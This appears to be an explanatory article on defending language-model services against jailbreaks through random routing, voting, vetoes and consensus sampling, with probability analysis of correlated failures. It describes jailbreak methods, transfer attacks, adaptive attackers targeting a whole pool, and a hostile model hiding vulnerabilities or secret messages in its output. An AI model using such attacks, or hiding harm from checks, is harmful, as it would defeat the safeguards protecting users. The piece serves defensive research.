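# Random routing and answer pooling across language models, and how shared jailbreak weaknesses limit them

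## Jailbreaks, transfer and the two ways of using several models

Random routing and answer pooling are two ways to defend services that run on large language models against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. A service that uses a single model depends entirely on how well that model resists. A service with several models, called a pool, can use a random router, which sends each query to one model drawn at random. It can also combine answers or verdicts from several models, which is called aggregation. Designers of both defenses hope that a jailbreak for one model will fail on the others.

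### How a model comes to refuse, and how a prompt gets round it

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, after which it will continue almost any passage, including harmful ones. Further training then shapes how it answers people. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to cover work from 2026, describes the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model curated prompts with the answers they want; for safety, these are harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and their preferences are used to steer the model towards the kind they favour.

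After this training the model refuses most plainly harmful requests, but the training does not delete what the model learned in pretraining. Peng and colleagues note that the harmful answer keeps some probability of appearing. A jailbreak raises that probability again. Developers can't simply train harder, because too much safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests as well.

People write many jailbreaks by hand. These jailbreaks work through their meaning, for example by giving the model a role to play, escalating a conversation step by step, or disguising a request. Writing them takes only a chat window and patience, and online communities share them. One dataset in the survey contains 1,405 such prompts from a single year.

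Optimized jailbreaks come from automated searches. Some searches need the model's weights, its internal numbers. The best-known of these uses the weights to find a string of characters, often one that looks like gibberish, that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a request. Other searches need only the model's replies. In one, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt based on each reply, often succeeding in fewer than 20 queries.

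Whether a jailbreak prompt was written by hand or optimized by machine is a poor guide to how many models it will break. There is some reason to expect hand-written prompts to work on many models and optimized ones to work only on the models used in the search. When Robey and colleagues designed the defense *SmoothLLM*, they found that machine-made prompts are brittle, and that changing a few characters can stop them working. But Peng and colleagues report that several optimized attacks also work well on models that were not used in the search.

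### Counting success

The usual measure of a jailbreak is the attack success rate, the share of attempts on a stated set of prompts that draw a harmful answer. To decide which answers are harmful, some studies have people read them, some look for stock phrases of refusal, and many now use another language model. Peng and colleagues are wary of the rate because it counts a fluent answer full of errors as a success, although such an answer gives nobody a dangerous capability, and because the language models used as judges have their own biases. Rates from studies with different prompts and different judges are therefore hard to compare.

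An attack's success also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of combined safeguards, reports two success rates for each attack, labelled "once" and "max_q", apparently for a single try and for a full allowance of queries. For one attack on a model with an output guard (a separate program that screens answers), the "once" rate was 35.25% and the "max_q" rate was 97%. The number of tries also matters for random routers, since the router can make a new random choice of model on each try.

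A jailbreak transfers when it was made for one model but also works on another. The attacker develops the prompt on the source model and then tries it on the target model. Transfer helps attackers because they can download a model with public weights, search for jailbreaks privately for as long as they like, and send only the successful ones to a commercial service that would have detected thousands of failed attempts. For a pool, transfer between members is the main concern, because using several models doesn't protect against a prompt that works on all of them.

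An adaptive attacker knows the defense and searches for prompts that defeat all of it. Tests with old prompts can't stand in for this, because those prompts were written to attack other systems. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a defense that appeared a month after the attack it answered and came with a "certified" guarantee, a mathematical proof of robustness. The proof covered only attackers who behaved in a certain way, and the paper's evaluation broke the claim. An adaptive attacker against a pool would work out which models are in it and look for one prompt that breaks them all.

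### One query, three models

Suppose a service has a pool of three chat models, A, B and C, and receives a jailbreak query that works on A but fails on B and C.

A random router sends each query to one of the three models, chosen with equal probability, and returns its answer. One time in three it picks A, and the user gets the harmful answer. Otherwise the user gets a refusal. The router costs no more to run than a single model. It inspects nothing, so its only protection is that the attacker doesn't know which model will reply. Compared with running only A, the router cuts this prompt's success rate from 100% to one in three, but it is worse than running only B, which refuses this prompt.

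How often the router picks a model also matters. If it picks again for every message, an attacker can resend the same prompt until it reaches A, which will probably not take long. If the service instead keeps each user on one model, an attacker assigned to B has to find another account or another prompt.

Aggregation sends the query to all three models before the user sees anything. With a vote, the majority decides. Free-text answers almost never match word for word, so the models usually vote on a verdict, such as whether to comply or whether an answer is harmful. Here B and C outvote A, and the user gets a refusal. A veto is stricter because a single objection blocks the answer. It would still block the answer if the jailbreak worked on both A and B. However, the service would also refuse any harmless question that even one of the three models wrongly refuses.

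A filter scores the three answers, discards the bad ones and returns one of the rest. If it discards only harmful answers, the user gets a refusal from B or C. Some filters also discard refusals to keep the service helpful. In the example, this leaves only A's harmful answer, which the user receives unless the scoring identifies it as harmful.

Roughly, a sampling rule releases an answer only if more than one model gives it a reasonably high probability. Otherwise, it samples again or returns no answer. A harmful answer that is likely under model A but very unlikely under B and C would rarely be released.

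All of these designs use more compute than the router because they run three models for each query, and the user has to wait for the slowest. If the jailbreak works on A, B and C, the vote is unanimous for the harmful answer, no model vetoes it, and the sampling rule is applied to three models that agree. A filter may still catch the answer if it scores answers well, but a service with one model could use the same filter.

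### Where the idea came from

Computer security had the ideas of random routing and pooling long before chatbots. That history explains why people thought of pooling models, but most of it has nothing to do with jailbreaks.

Random routing is based on moving target defense. Vagoun (2016) argues in *Challenges of Engineering Cybersecurity* that defenders should keep changing their systems, because attackers can take their time studying a system that stays the same and collecting ways into it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists the aims of moving target defense as increasing attackers' uncertainty, shortening their window of opportunity and making probing take more effort. Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016) add that defenders may try to make systems more dynamic, more random or more diverse. A random router combines randomness with diversity, and it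 needs both because attackers can learn a fixed rotation and choosing randomly among near-identical models makes little difference.

Aggregation has a precedent in N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s. Several teams independently write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on the same input, and a voter compares the outputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that with three versions, two correct ones are enough to outvote a faulty one. It also reports new interest in the method now that language models write code cheaply. Engineers have also used a veto, as in a Swedish railway system where two programs controlled the signals and the lights went red if they disagreed.

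The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. All 27 then ran on a million more, with a 28th, heavily tested program as the reference for correct output.

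Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of them. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 tests with multiple failures, a tenth of the observed number. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

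Their analysis of the faults is perhaps more useful here than the statistics. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers made the same mistake about comparing angles, and the specification did not cause it. Being taught at the same university does not explain the common faults either, since all those in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They cautioned that the program was small and that the result might not hold for other problems. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Advocates of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms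 of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of inaccurate accounts of what they had done.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal for language models in *PromptRobust*, suggesting that varied models be trained independently and their outputs combined. They reasoned that an attack on one model is less likely to fool a varied group. They based this on their own tests, in which prompts with words swapped for similar ones cut ChatGPT's scores by 34% on average. The most damaging prompts made on ChatGPT lowered the scores of two other models, Flan-T5-large and UL2, by only 5% and 8%, though the results varied a lot from case to case.

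This is weak evidence for a defense against jailbreaks, because the attacks put typos, synonyms and rewordings into instructions for ordinary tasks such as sentiment classification. An attack succeeded if it caused a wrong label or a worse translation. Zhu and colleagues also note that an attacker can respond by building prompts against a whole group of models at once, which may make them transfer better.

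Later in 2023, in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan presented what they called the first moving target defense for language models. It filters the answers of eight models and picks at random among those left, so in the terms used here it is aggregation with a random last step. Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) point out in *FlexLLM* that many defenses need access to a model's internals or further training, and a company that rents its models through an online interface has neither option. It can still choose which model to call, which is part of the appeal of using several.

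The survey by Peng and colleagues lists random selection among several models as a form of moving target defense, and says that it significantly reduces both attack success and refusals. It cites *SmoothLLM* for this, but that defense randomly alters several copies of the prompt and combines the results, all from the same model. The claim fits the eight-model system better. The entry shows that the idea had reached the surveys, but it should not count as separate evidence that the idea works.

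### The question

Knight and Leveson's question about programs applies almost unchanged to pools of chat models. The models come from different companies, but their developers train them on much of the same text, with similar methods, to refuse similar requests, so it would not be surprising if they failed on the same prompts. Their failures are correlated if they fail together more often than their separate attack success rates would imply. With no overlap, a jailbreak for model A would never work on B or C, and any vote or veto would stop it, while with complete overlap three models would protect no better than one. Real pools lie somewhere between these extremes, and the useful questions are how far their members fail on the same prompts and how much protection that leaves.

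## How correlation changes the odds for a random router and for a vote

Correlated failure hurts a random router and a vote in different ways. A router runs one model per query, so two models can't fail together on the same query, but a single prompt that works well on every member still hurts it. A vote or veto runs several models on the same prompt and lets a jailbreak through when enough of them fail at once.

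### The router's weighted mean

Take one fixed prompt and a pool of n models. Write pᵢ for the chance that the prompt breaks model i, and wᵢ for the share of queries that the router sends to model i, where the shares add up to 1. The attacker succeeds when the router draws a model and that model then complies, so the chance of success per try is

q = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

This is the weighted mean of the members' rates. No term involves two models, so correlation does not change it. Two models that always fail together give the same q as two that never fail together, provided their separate rates are the same.

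On any given prompt, a random router's attack success rate is the weighted mean of its members' rates, so the router can't do better than the member that resists that prompt best. Its average over a fixed list of prompts is likewise the weighted mean of the members' averages, so on such a test it can at best match the best model in the pool. If a router has any value, it comes from the fact that the defender must choose a setup first and the attacker then picks a prompt to suit it.

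Suppose prompt A breaks model 1 with chance 0.9 and model 2 with chance 0.1, and prompt B does the reverse. If a service runs only one of the models, the attacker can use the prompt that works best on it and succeed with chance 0.9. If a router splits queries 50/50, prompt A succeeds with chance 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and so does prompt B. An uneven split helps the attacker. For example, if 70% of queries go to model 1, prompt A succeeds with chance 0.66.

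A third prompt, C, breaks each model with chance 0.6. An attacker facing only model 1 would do much better with A, and one facing only model 2 would do better with B. Against the router, though, C is the attacker's best prompt and succeeds with chance 0.6. The defender can't lower that chance by changing the split, because C works equally well on both models. If the attacker finds a prompt that breaks each model with chance 0.9, the router no longer helps.

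If the attacker can search until they find one prompt that works on both models, it does not help much that most jailbreaks for model 1 fail on model 2. For random routing to help, the models also need to be about equally hard to break. If the worst prompt for model 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 and the worst for model 2 with only 0.3, a 50/50 router gives the attacker at least a 0.45 chance, so the defender would do better to run model 2 alone.

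If the router picks a new model at random for every message, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance that a single try succeeds. With q = 0.5, as in the example, the chance is about 0.97 after five tries.

### Two models and a veto

If the service instead uses two models, each with a veto, the attacker has to break both at once, so the odds of success depend heavily on how correlated the models' weaknesses are.

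Draw a prompt at random from some set. Let X₁ equal 1 if the prompt breaks model 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and define X₂ in the same way for model 2. The averages of X₁ and X₂ are the two models' attack success rates, p₁ and p₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both models fail, so its average is the chance of a joint failure. The covariance of X₁ and X₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, that is, P(both broken) − p₁p₂. The standard deviation of a variable that is 1 with chance p and 0 otherwise is √(p(1 − p)). The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and rearranging gives

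P(both broken) = p₁p₂ + r √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If each model fails on 20% of prompts, the square root is 0.16. With r = 0, both models fail together on 4% of prompts, a fifth of the single-model rate. With r = 0.5 they fail together on 12%. With r = 0.8 they fail together on 16.8%, so the second model removes only about a sixth of the successful attacks, and with r = 1 it removes none.

The same numbers also give transfer rates. When the two models have the same rate p, a prompt that breaks model 1 also breaks model 2 with chance p + r(1 − p). In the example, this chance is 0.2 at r = 0, 0.6 at r = 0.5 and 0.84 at r = 0.8.

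Correlation matters more when the models are hard to break. If two models each fail on 1% of prompts and their failures are independent, a veto lets through one prompt in 10,000. With r = 0.5, it lets through about 50. For rare failures, the joint rate is roughly r times p, where p is each model's failure rate, and the p₁p₂ term expected under independence adds little. Improving each model separately without changing r therefore reduces the veto's failure rate only in about the same proportion.

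Correlation can also be negative. If two models each fail on 20% of prompts but never on the same ones, r is −0.25 and a veto stops every attack in the set. When two models have different failure rates, r can't reach 1. With rates of 20% and 10%, for example, they can't both fail on more than 10% of prompts, so r is at most about 0.67. This makes r awkward for comparing pairs of models whose rates differ. Whether real chat models have r closer to 0 or to 0.8 has to be measured.

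### Prompt difficulty

Models whose developers had no contact with each other can still have a positive r. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why this can happen in N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*.

Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programmers who could each write a version of a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of that population whose version would fail on x. Versions drawn at random are independent in the sense that none influences another. Two of them both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their chance of failing together on a random input is the mean of θ². If their failures were independent, that chance would be the square of the mean of θ, and the two are equal only if θ has no variance. Eckhardt and Lee therefore conclude that failures are independent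 only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never come up, and that the variance of θ measures the departure from independence.

Two coins can be correlated without affecting each other if they share a condition. If each coin comes up tails with chance 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely, then each coin gives tails half the time. But both give tails with chance 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if they were independent.

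Here prompts replace inputs and models replace programs, so θ is prompt difficulty, or how readily a prompt breaks models in general. Suppose half of the prompts in a set each break any model with chance 0.4, independently across models, and the other half never work. Each model then has an attack success rate of 0.2. Two models both fail on 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08 of prompts, twice the 0.04 that independence would predict, even though r in the identity above is only 0.25.

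Correlation also weakens a majority vote of three models. For a prompt that breaks each model with chance θ, at least two of the three fail with chance 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³. At θ = 0.4 this is 0.352, so over the whole set the vote fails on 0.176 of prompts. Assuming independence, with each model failing on 0.2 of prompts, would give 0.104. The vote still improves on a single model, but only from 0.2 to 0.176.

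Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a case closer to flight software. About 99% of inputs never cause a failure, the worst inputs cause one version in ten to fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote of five versions would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude. Because inputs vary in difficulty, the vote cuts it by about two, and getting below one in a billion takes seventeen versions instead of the five calculated under independence. Eckhardt and Lee chose these distributions themselves, since nobody had data on θ at the time, so the figures show how large the error from assuming independence can be but don't measure it in any real system.

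Adding voters can also raise the failure rate. If an input breaks more than half of the population, a majority of voters will probably be wrong, and adding voters makes that nearly certain. Suppose a third of prompts break any given model with probability 0.6 and the rest never work. Each model again fails on 0.2 of prompts, but a vote of three fails on 0.216, and a vote of very many fails on nearly one third. One of Eckhardt and Lee's examples does best with seven versions and gets worse with more.

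This is the main fact about majority votes for an attacker who picks the prompt. The table gives the probability that a prompt gets through if it breaks each of three models independently and with the same probability.

| Chance on each model | Random router | Majority of three | Veto by any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.064 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.216 |
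| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.729 |

The majority vote is much better than a single model against a weak jailbreak, but worse against a strong one that works on all three models, and it costs three times as much to run. With these numbers, the veto always helps, though not by much at 0.9, and it refuses more harmless questions.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe these failure patterns, and a second set of prompts supports them. In this set, one prompt in 17 breaks every model every time, and each of the others breaks any model with probability 0.15. Each model's failure rate is again 0.2, and any two models again fail together on 0.08 of prompts, so r is again 0.25. But a majority of three now fails on 0.116 of prompts rather than the earlier 0.176, and all three fail together on 0.062 rather than 0.032. An attacker who finds one of the prompts that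 break every model has a 100% success rate with it against any pool drawn from this population. Such prompts show up in prompt-by-prompt results but not in failure rates or pairwise correlations.

Some assumptions of Eckhardt and Lee's model fit chat models badly. It treats the versions as a random sample from one population, which a company's pool is not. If one developer trains on another's outputs, their models can share more weaknesses than prompt difficulty alone would produce. Real models also have different vulnerability profiles, which can reduce shared failures. For example, model 1 may be weak against role play and model 2 against disguised requests. In the general formula, the fraction of prompts on which two models with separate random draws both fail is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of their profiles. If the profiles are identical, the covariance is the variance of θ, which is the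 1985 result. If they are opposite, as for prompts A and B in the router example, the covariance is negative and a veto does better than independence would suggest. Eckhardt and Lee note that a particular pair of versions may fail on entirely different inputs, even though the average pair does not. So a defender has some reason to compare models' profiles when choosing a pool.

Knight and Leveson's programs fit the difficulty account well, since separate teams made mistakes in the same places. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper, credits Eckhardt and Lee with the idea that demands on a program vary in "difficulty". It examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Safety training could plausibly do the same to chat models if every developer trains against the same published jailbreaks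 and the prompts that still work are the ones that work on every developer's models.

### Randomized ensembles of image classifiers

Most of the theory of random routing comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker changes a picture's pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, but the classifier gives the picture a wrong label. A randomized ensemble is a random router that picks a classifier at random for each picture.

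Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue for randomized defenses. They treat attack and defense as a game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker, who knows the classifier, picks the changes to the images. They prove that the game has no stable outcome if the defender uses one fixed classifier, because once the defender retrains against the current attack, a different attack becomes the best one. They also prove that a defender can always improve on a fixed classifier by choosing at random between it and a second one, designed as the best response to the attack on the first.

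In their toy example, the attacker can win on 8 points against the plain classifier. Moving the classifier's boundary to protect those points exposes some new ones, leaving 7 in total. Choosing at random between the old and new boundaries, each half the time, lowers the average to 6.5, because six of the old attacks now work only half the time, while three new attacks also work half the time.

The proof assumes that there are two classes, that the attacker does not randomize, and that the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing pictures. Without a penalty, the attacker could change every picture and the outcome would be trivial, because the defender could do nothing. To test the idea, Pinot and colleagues trained one classifier on attacked pictures, a standard method called adversarial training, and a second on pictures altered to fool the first. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs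 in ten classes, a mixture of the two labelled 55% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 42% for the first classifier alone.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) finds that the same kind of mixture is actually weaker than the single classifier. Pinot and colleagues' attack took account of the mixture and its exact weights, but its search was flawed. It looked for the change in pixels that most increased the mixture's average loss, a measure of how wrong the members are. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for simple linear classifiers, this search in effect attacks a blend of the members that is not itself in the ensemble. The search can end on a change that lies between two effective ones and fools neither member, even though either effective one would have fooled the ensemble half the time.

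Their own attack takes the members one at a time, looks for a change that fools the member, and keeps it only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. For one type of network on CIFAR-10, the mixture's measured accuracy under attack fell from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of the single adversarially trained classifier. The mixture was less accurate than the single classifier on all five types of network and all four image datasets tested.

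Another of their tests is perhaps more worrying for anyone hoping to build a pool from models with low transfer. They took three classifiers that other researchers had trained specifically to fail on different changes. Each was about 87% accurate on changes made for the other two, and almost never right on changes made for itself. A router over the three seemed to reach 43% accuracy under the older attack, but reached only 15% under the new one. Although attacks made for one member rarely transferred to the others, some changes fooled most of the members at once, and a search aimed at the whole ensemble found them.

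### When mixing helps

Theorists then worked out when randomization helps at all. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, start from the weighted sum given above for the router and let the attacker choose the best change for each picture. Call the share of pictures on which the attacker can fool classifier i its risk, ηᵢ. For two classifiers the answer is complete. Let s be the share of pictures on which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same change. Mixing beats the better classifier if and only if

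s > |η₁ − η₂|

and then the best mix is 50/50, with a risk of ½(η₁ + η₂ − s). Otherwise the defender should use the better classifier alone. With risks of 0.4 and 0.5 and s = 0.3, for instance, the mixture has a risk of 0.3.

This explains what went wrong with the 2020 design. Its second classifier had a risk of 1, so the gap between the two risks was wide and s would have had to be very large. An uneven split, which the earlier experiments had favoured, can't be the only best split for two classifiers. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that s is hard to make large in practice because attacks transfer between classifiers.

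For more than two classifiers, with risks η₁ to ηₙ in ascending order, the mixture's risk is at most ηₙ and at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on, up to ηₙ/n. If all n classifiers have the same risk, random routing can at best divide it by n. If the second-best classifier has more than twice the risk of the best, a mixture of those two can't beat the best. The upper bound gives random routing a modest advantage over ensembles that add up the members' scores and return the label with the highest total. Those ensembles can do worse than every member.

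Dbouk and Shanbhag also used this theory to train ensembles, which they tested with their stronger attack. Five small networks, with the router running one per picture, reached 47.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, against 42.0% for one network alone. Five networks given ordinary adversarial training separately, from different random starts, reached 45.8%, so deliberately training for diversity added less than two percentage points. If all five had the single network's risk of 0.58, the bound would allow a risk as low as 0.12, or 88% accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge that real ensembles fall far short of this.

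*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same idea exact for any number of classifiers. The mixture's risk equals the weighted average of its members' risks minus a quantity called the matching penny gap. For one picture, the gap is the total weight of the members that the attacker could fool separately, minus the largest total weight that it could fool with one change. If, on every picture, a single change fools all the vulnerable members, the gap is zero and the mixture's risk is the average, which is higher than the best member's unless all the members have equal risk. In one of the paper's small constructed examples, two classifiers each have a risk of 1/3, and an even mix of them has a risk of 1/4.

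They also prove a result that counts against routers. In a problem with two classes, for any randomized ensemble there is a fixed weighted vote of the same members that does at least as well. The proof replaces the mixture with threshold rules of the form "answer yes if members with more than a share t of the weight say yes". Averaged over all values of t between 0 and 1, these rules make the same errors as the mixture. A change that fools a strict threshold on a given picture also fools the looser ones, or the other way round, so an attacker does as well with one change against all the rules as with a separate change against each. The average risk of the fixed rules therefore equals the risk of the mixture, and some threshold must be at least as good as that average.

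Pinot and colleagues proved that randomization always wins, but they allow any classifier and penalize the attacker. The threshold result has no penalty and builds its vote from the given members, so the two results don't contradict each other. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, caution that this two-class theory gives only limited insight into problems with more classes.

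### What carries over to chat models

All of these experiments used image classifiers, but much of the theory applies to language models with little adjustment. A harmful request replaces the picture, all its possible wordings replace the changes to the pixels, and a harmful answer replaces the wrong label. Dbouk and Shanbhag's results assume nothing about how the classifiers work and don't require the changes to be small.

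They assume that each classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Chat models usually sample their answers, so a prompt may work on one try and fail on the next. Suppose prompt A works only on model 1, with chance 0.9, and prompt B only on model 2, with chance 0.6. The best router then sends 40% of queries to model 1 and 60% to model 2 instead of splitting them evenly, so either prompt succeeds with chance 0.36. The limit for equally breakable models still holds. If each of n models has some prompt that breaks it with chance η, at least one model receives 1/n or more of the traffic, and the prompt that breaks that model succeeds with chance at least η/n.

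The result about votes also partly applies here. Whether to comply with a request is a two-class question, so some threshold vote should make no more errors than the router. Those errors include refusals of harmless requests, and the best threshold depends on how common such requests are. The vote costs more to run, so a company with a fixed computing budget might reasonably compare the router with one larger model rather than with a vote.

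Two differences make the image results look too optimistic for chat models. First, an attacker on images may only change pixels slightly, while a jailbreak can use any wording that fits in the prompt, which leaves far more room for an attack that works on every model in the pool. Second, these papers measure risk as an average over one random draw per image, but someone trying to jailbreak a chat service can usually make many independent attempts and needs only one success. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention this threat but set it aside because they study the long-run average. A third difference favours the defender, because the theory gives the attacker full knowledge of every classifier, while a company need not reveal which models are in its pool. An attacker who can send enough queries may still be able to work some of that out.

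## Rules for combining answers that carry a guarantee

An operator can't know in advance how often a pool's members will fail on the same prompts, so some researchers have looked for combining rules that come with a proof. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, November 2025) proposes one called consensus sampling. It was designed mainly for a pool member that is secretly hostile, rather than for jailbreaks. Such a model could hide harm where no inspection can find it, such as a security hole in working code or a secret message in a picture. Even if nobody can recognise a bad answer by looking at it, one can still check whether other models would have given the same answer.

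### How consensus sampling works

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token has a known probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the model would have written any given answer, including one that another model wrote. By contrast, Kalai (2025) points out in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that a person who sees a picture of a cat can't say how likely they were to draw exactly that cat.

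The operator of a pool with k members chooses two numbers. The first, s, is how many members the operator assumes to be safe, without needing to know which ones. The second, R, is the largest number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks a member at random, and that member writes a candidate answer. This is the same as drawing from the average of the members' distributions, and it is all that a uniform random router does.
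2. The system calculates the probability that each of the k members would have given this exact answer.
3. The system averages the s lowest of these probabilities, divides the result by the average of all k, and accepts the candidate with that probability.

After a rejection the system starts a new round, and after R rejections it abstains, which means that the user gets no answer.

If every member is about equally likely to give the candidate, the ratio in step 3 is close to 1 and the rule almost always accepts it. If one member often gives the candidate but the s members least likely to give it almost never would, the ratio is close to 0 and the rule almost always rejects it. The rule will therefore sometimes reject an excellent answer that only one member could have found. Kalai and colleagues accept this because an answer that only one member gives might also come from a malicious member.

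### Two answers and three models

Suppose a jailbreak makes three models comply with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 1, respectively, and the operator assumes two of them are safe. For simplicity, all harmful answers count as one answer and all refusals as another.

| | Harmful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of all three | 0.433 | 0.567 |
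| Average of the two lowest | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Chance of accepting such a candidate | 0.35 | 0.71 |

A uniform router gives a harmful answer 43% of the time. Consensus sampling draws the same candidates but is about twice as likely to accept a refusal as a harmful answer. Each round ends with a harmful answer 15% of the time, a refusal 40% of the time and a rejection 45% of the time. About 27% of the system's answers (0.15/0.55) are harmful, however many rounds the operator allows. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is 0.45^R, which is 45% with one round and under 2% with five.

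Abstaining on a harmful request protects as well as refusing, so it is fairer to compare the router's 43% with the share of all queries that get a harmful answer under consensus sampling. That share is 15% with one round and approaches 27% as the rounds increase. A majority vote of the same three models would comply 28% of the time, because model 3 always complies and only one of the others has to comply to make a majority. With many rounds, consensus sampling does about as well here as a majority vote.

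### The bound on risk

The proof rests on a cancellation. Write f(y) for the average probability that all k members give answer y, and g(y) for the average of the s lowest probabilities. The system draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so a round ends with y with probability g(y). The true average among any s safe members is at least g(y), because g(y) uses the s lowest values. Adding this up over all unsafe answers and all rounds gives

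P(unsafe answer) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest members)

where a member's risk is its own chance of giving an unsafe answer to that prompt. Nobody has to define "unsafe" for the proof to work, since it holds for every set of answers one might want to forbid, on every prompt, whatever the remaining members do. It even holds if they conspire.

In the example, the two safest models have an average risk of 0.15. The bound is 15% for one round, which is exact, and 30% for two rounds, where the true risk is 22%. From seven rounds on, the bound exceeds 100% and is no longer useful. A second bound from the same paper still applies. It limits the risk to the safest models' average risk divided by Z, the chance that a round ends in an answer. Here Z is 0.55, which again gives 27%.

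### Overlap and the bound on abstention

The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, so everything depends on how small Z can get. A system that always abstains satisfies the risk bound perfectly and is useless. To limit abstention, Kalai and colleagues define the overlap of the safe members. For each possible answer, take the lowest probability that any safe member assigns to it, then add these up over all answers:

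Δ = Σ_y min_i pᵢ(y)

Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never give the same answer have an overlap of 0.

In their example, two of the three models are safe. The hostile model can assign zero probability to any answer, but the second-lowest probability for that answer is still at least the lower of the two safe models' probabilities. Averaging the two lowest probabilities therefore gives at least half of that safe minimum, so Z is at least Δ/2. If the overlap Δ is at least 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 and the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. This argument requires a majority of safe models, although the risk bound does not.

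Getting abstention below 1% in this case can take 44 rounds. By the second ceiling, the risk can then be up to ten times the safe models' average. That is still negligible if the average is one in a billion, but if the average is 5%, the ceiling is 50%. Kalai mentions roughly these numbers in his talk, guessing that today's models may have about a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and concludes that the guarantee means less at that rate. He expects it to be useful against harms that an aligned model would almost never produce, such as deliberately planted vulnerabilities.

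### When the jailbreak works on a second model

If the same jailbreak also breaks model 2 completely, the chances of complying become 0.1, 1 and 1, and a uniform router complies 70% of the time. For the harmful answer, the two lowest probabilities are 0.1 and 1, which average 0.55. For a refusal, they are both 0, so the system rejects every refusal that model 1 writes. Each round ends with a harmful answer 55% of the time and a rejection 45% of the time, so every answer the system gives is compliant.

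With five rounds, 98% of queries get a harmful answer, so consensus sampling does worse than the router it was meant to improve on. The abstention rate is still 0.45^R, so an operator who watched only that rate would not notice the problem. The proof still holds, but its bound is now 55% for a single round. It guarantees safety only if s members are safe on the prompt, and a jailbreak that works on several members removes that condition.

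Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training, than against jailbreaks. To defeat the pool with a backdoor, the attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s members. Jailbreaks don't have to be planted, and some already work across many models, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that models would first have to become safer through better training.

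A more cautious operator could set s to 1. In the case with two broken models, a round would then release a harmful answer 10% of the time and otherwise release nothing, so a one-round system would be as safe as model 1 alone. But Kalai and colleagues note that a single hostile member can then force the system to abstain on any question. They also prove that no other rule can both abstain less and have a smaller worst-case multiple of the safe members' risk.

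The bounds also apply to only one call at a time. With a single round and the original chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 1, an attacker who sends the prompt five times has a 56% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### Long answers

For ordinary text, low overlap may be a bigger obstacle than jailbreaks, because the overlap between two language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two models that differ only in their preferred punctuation.

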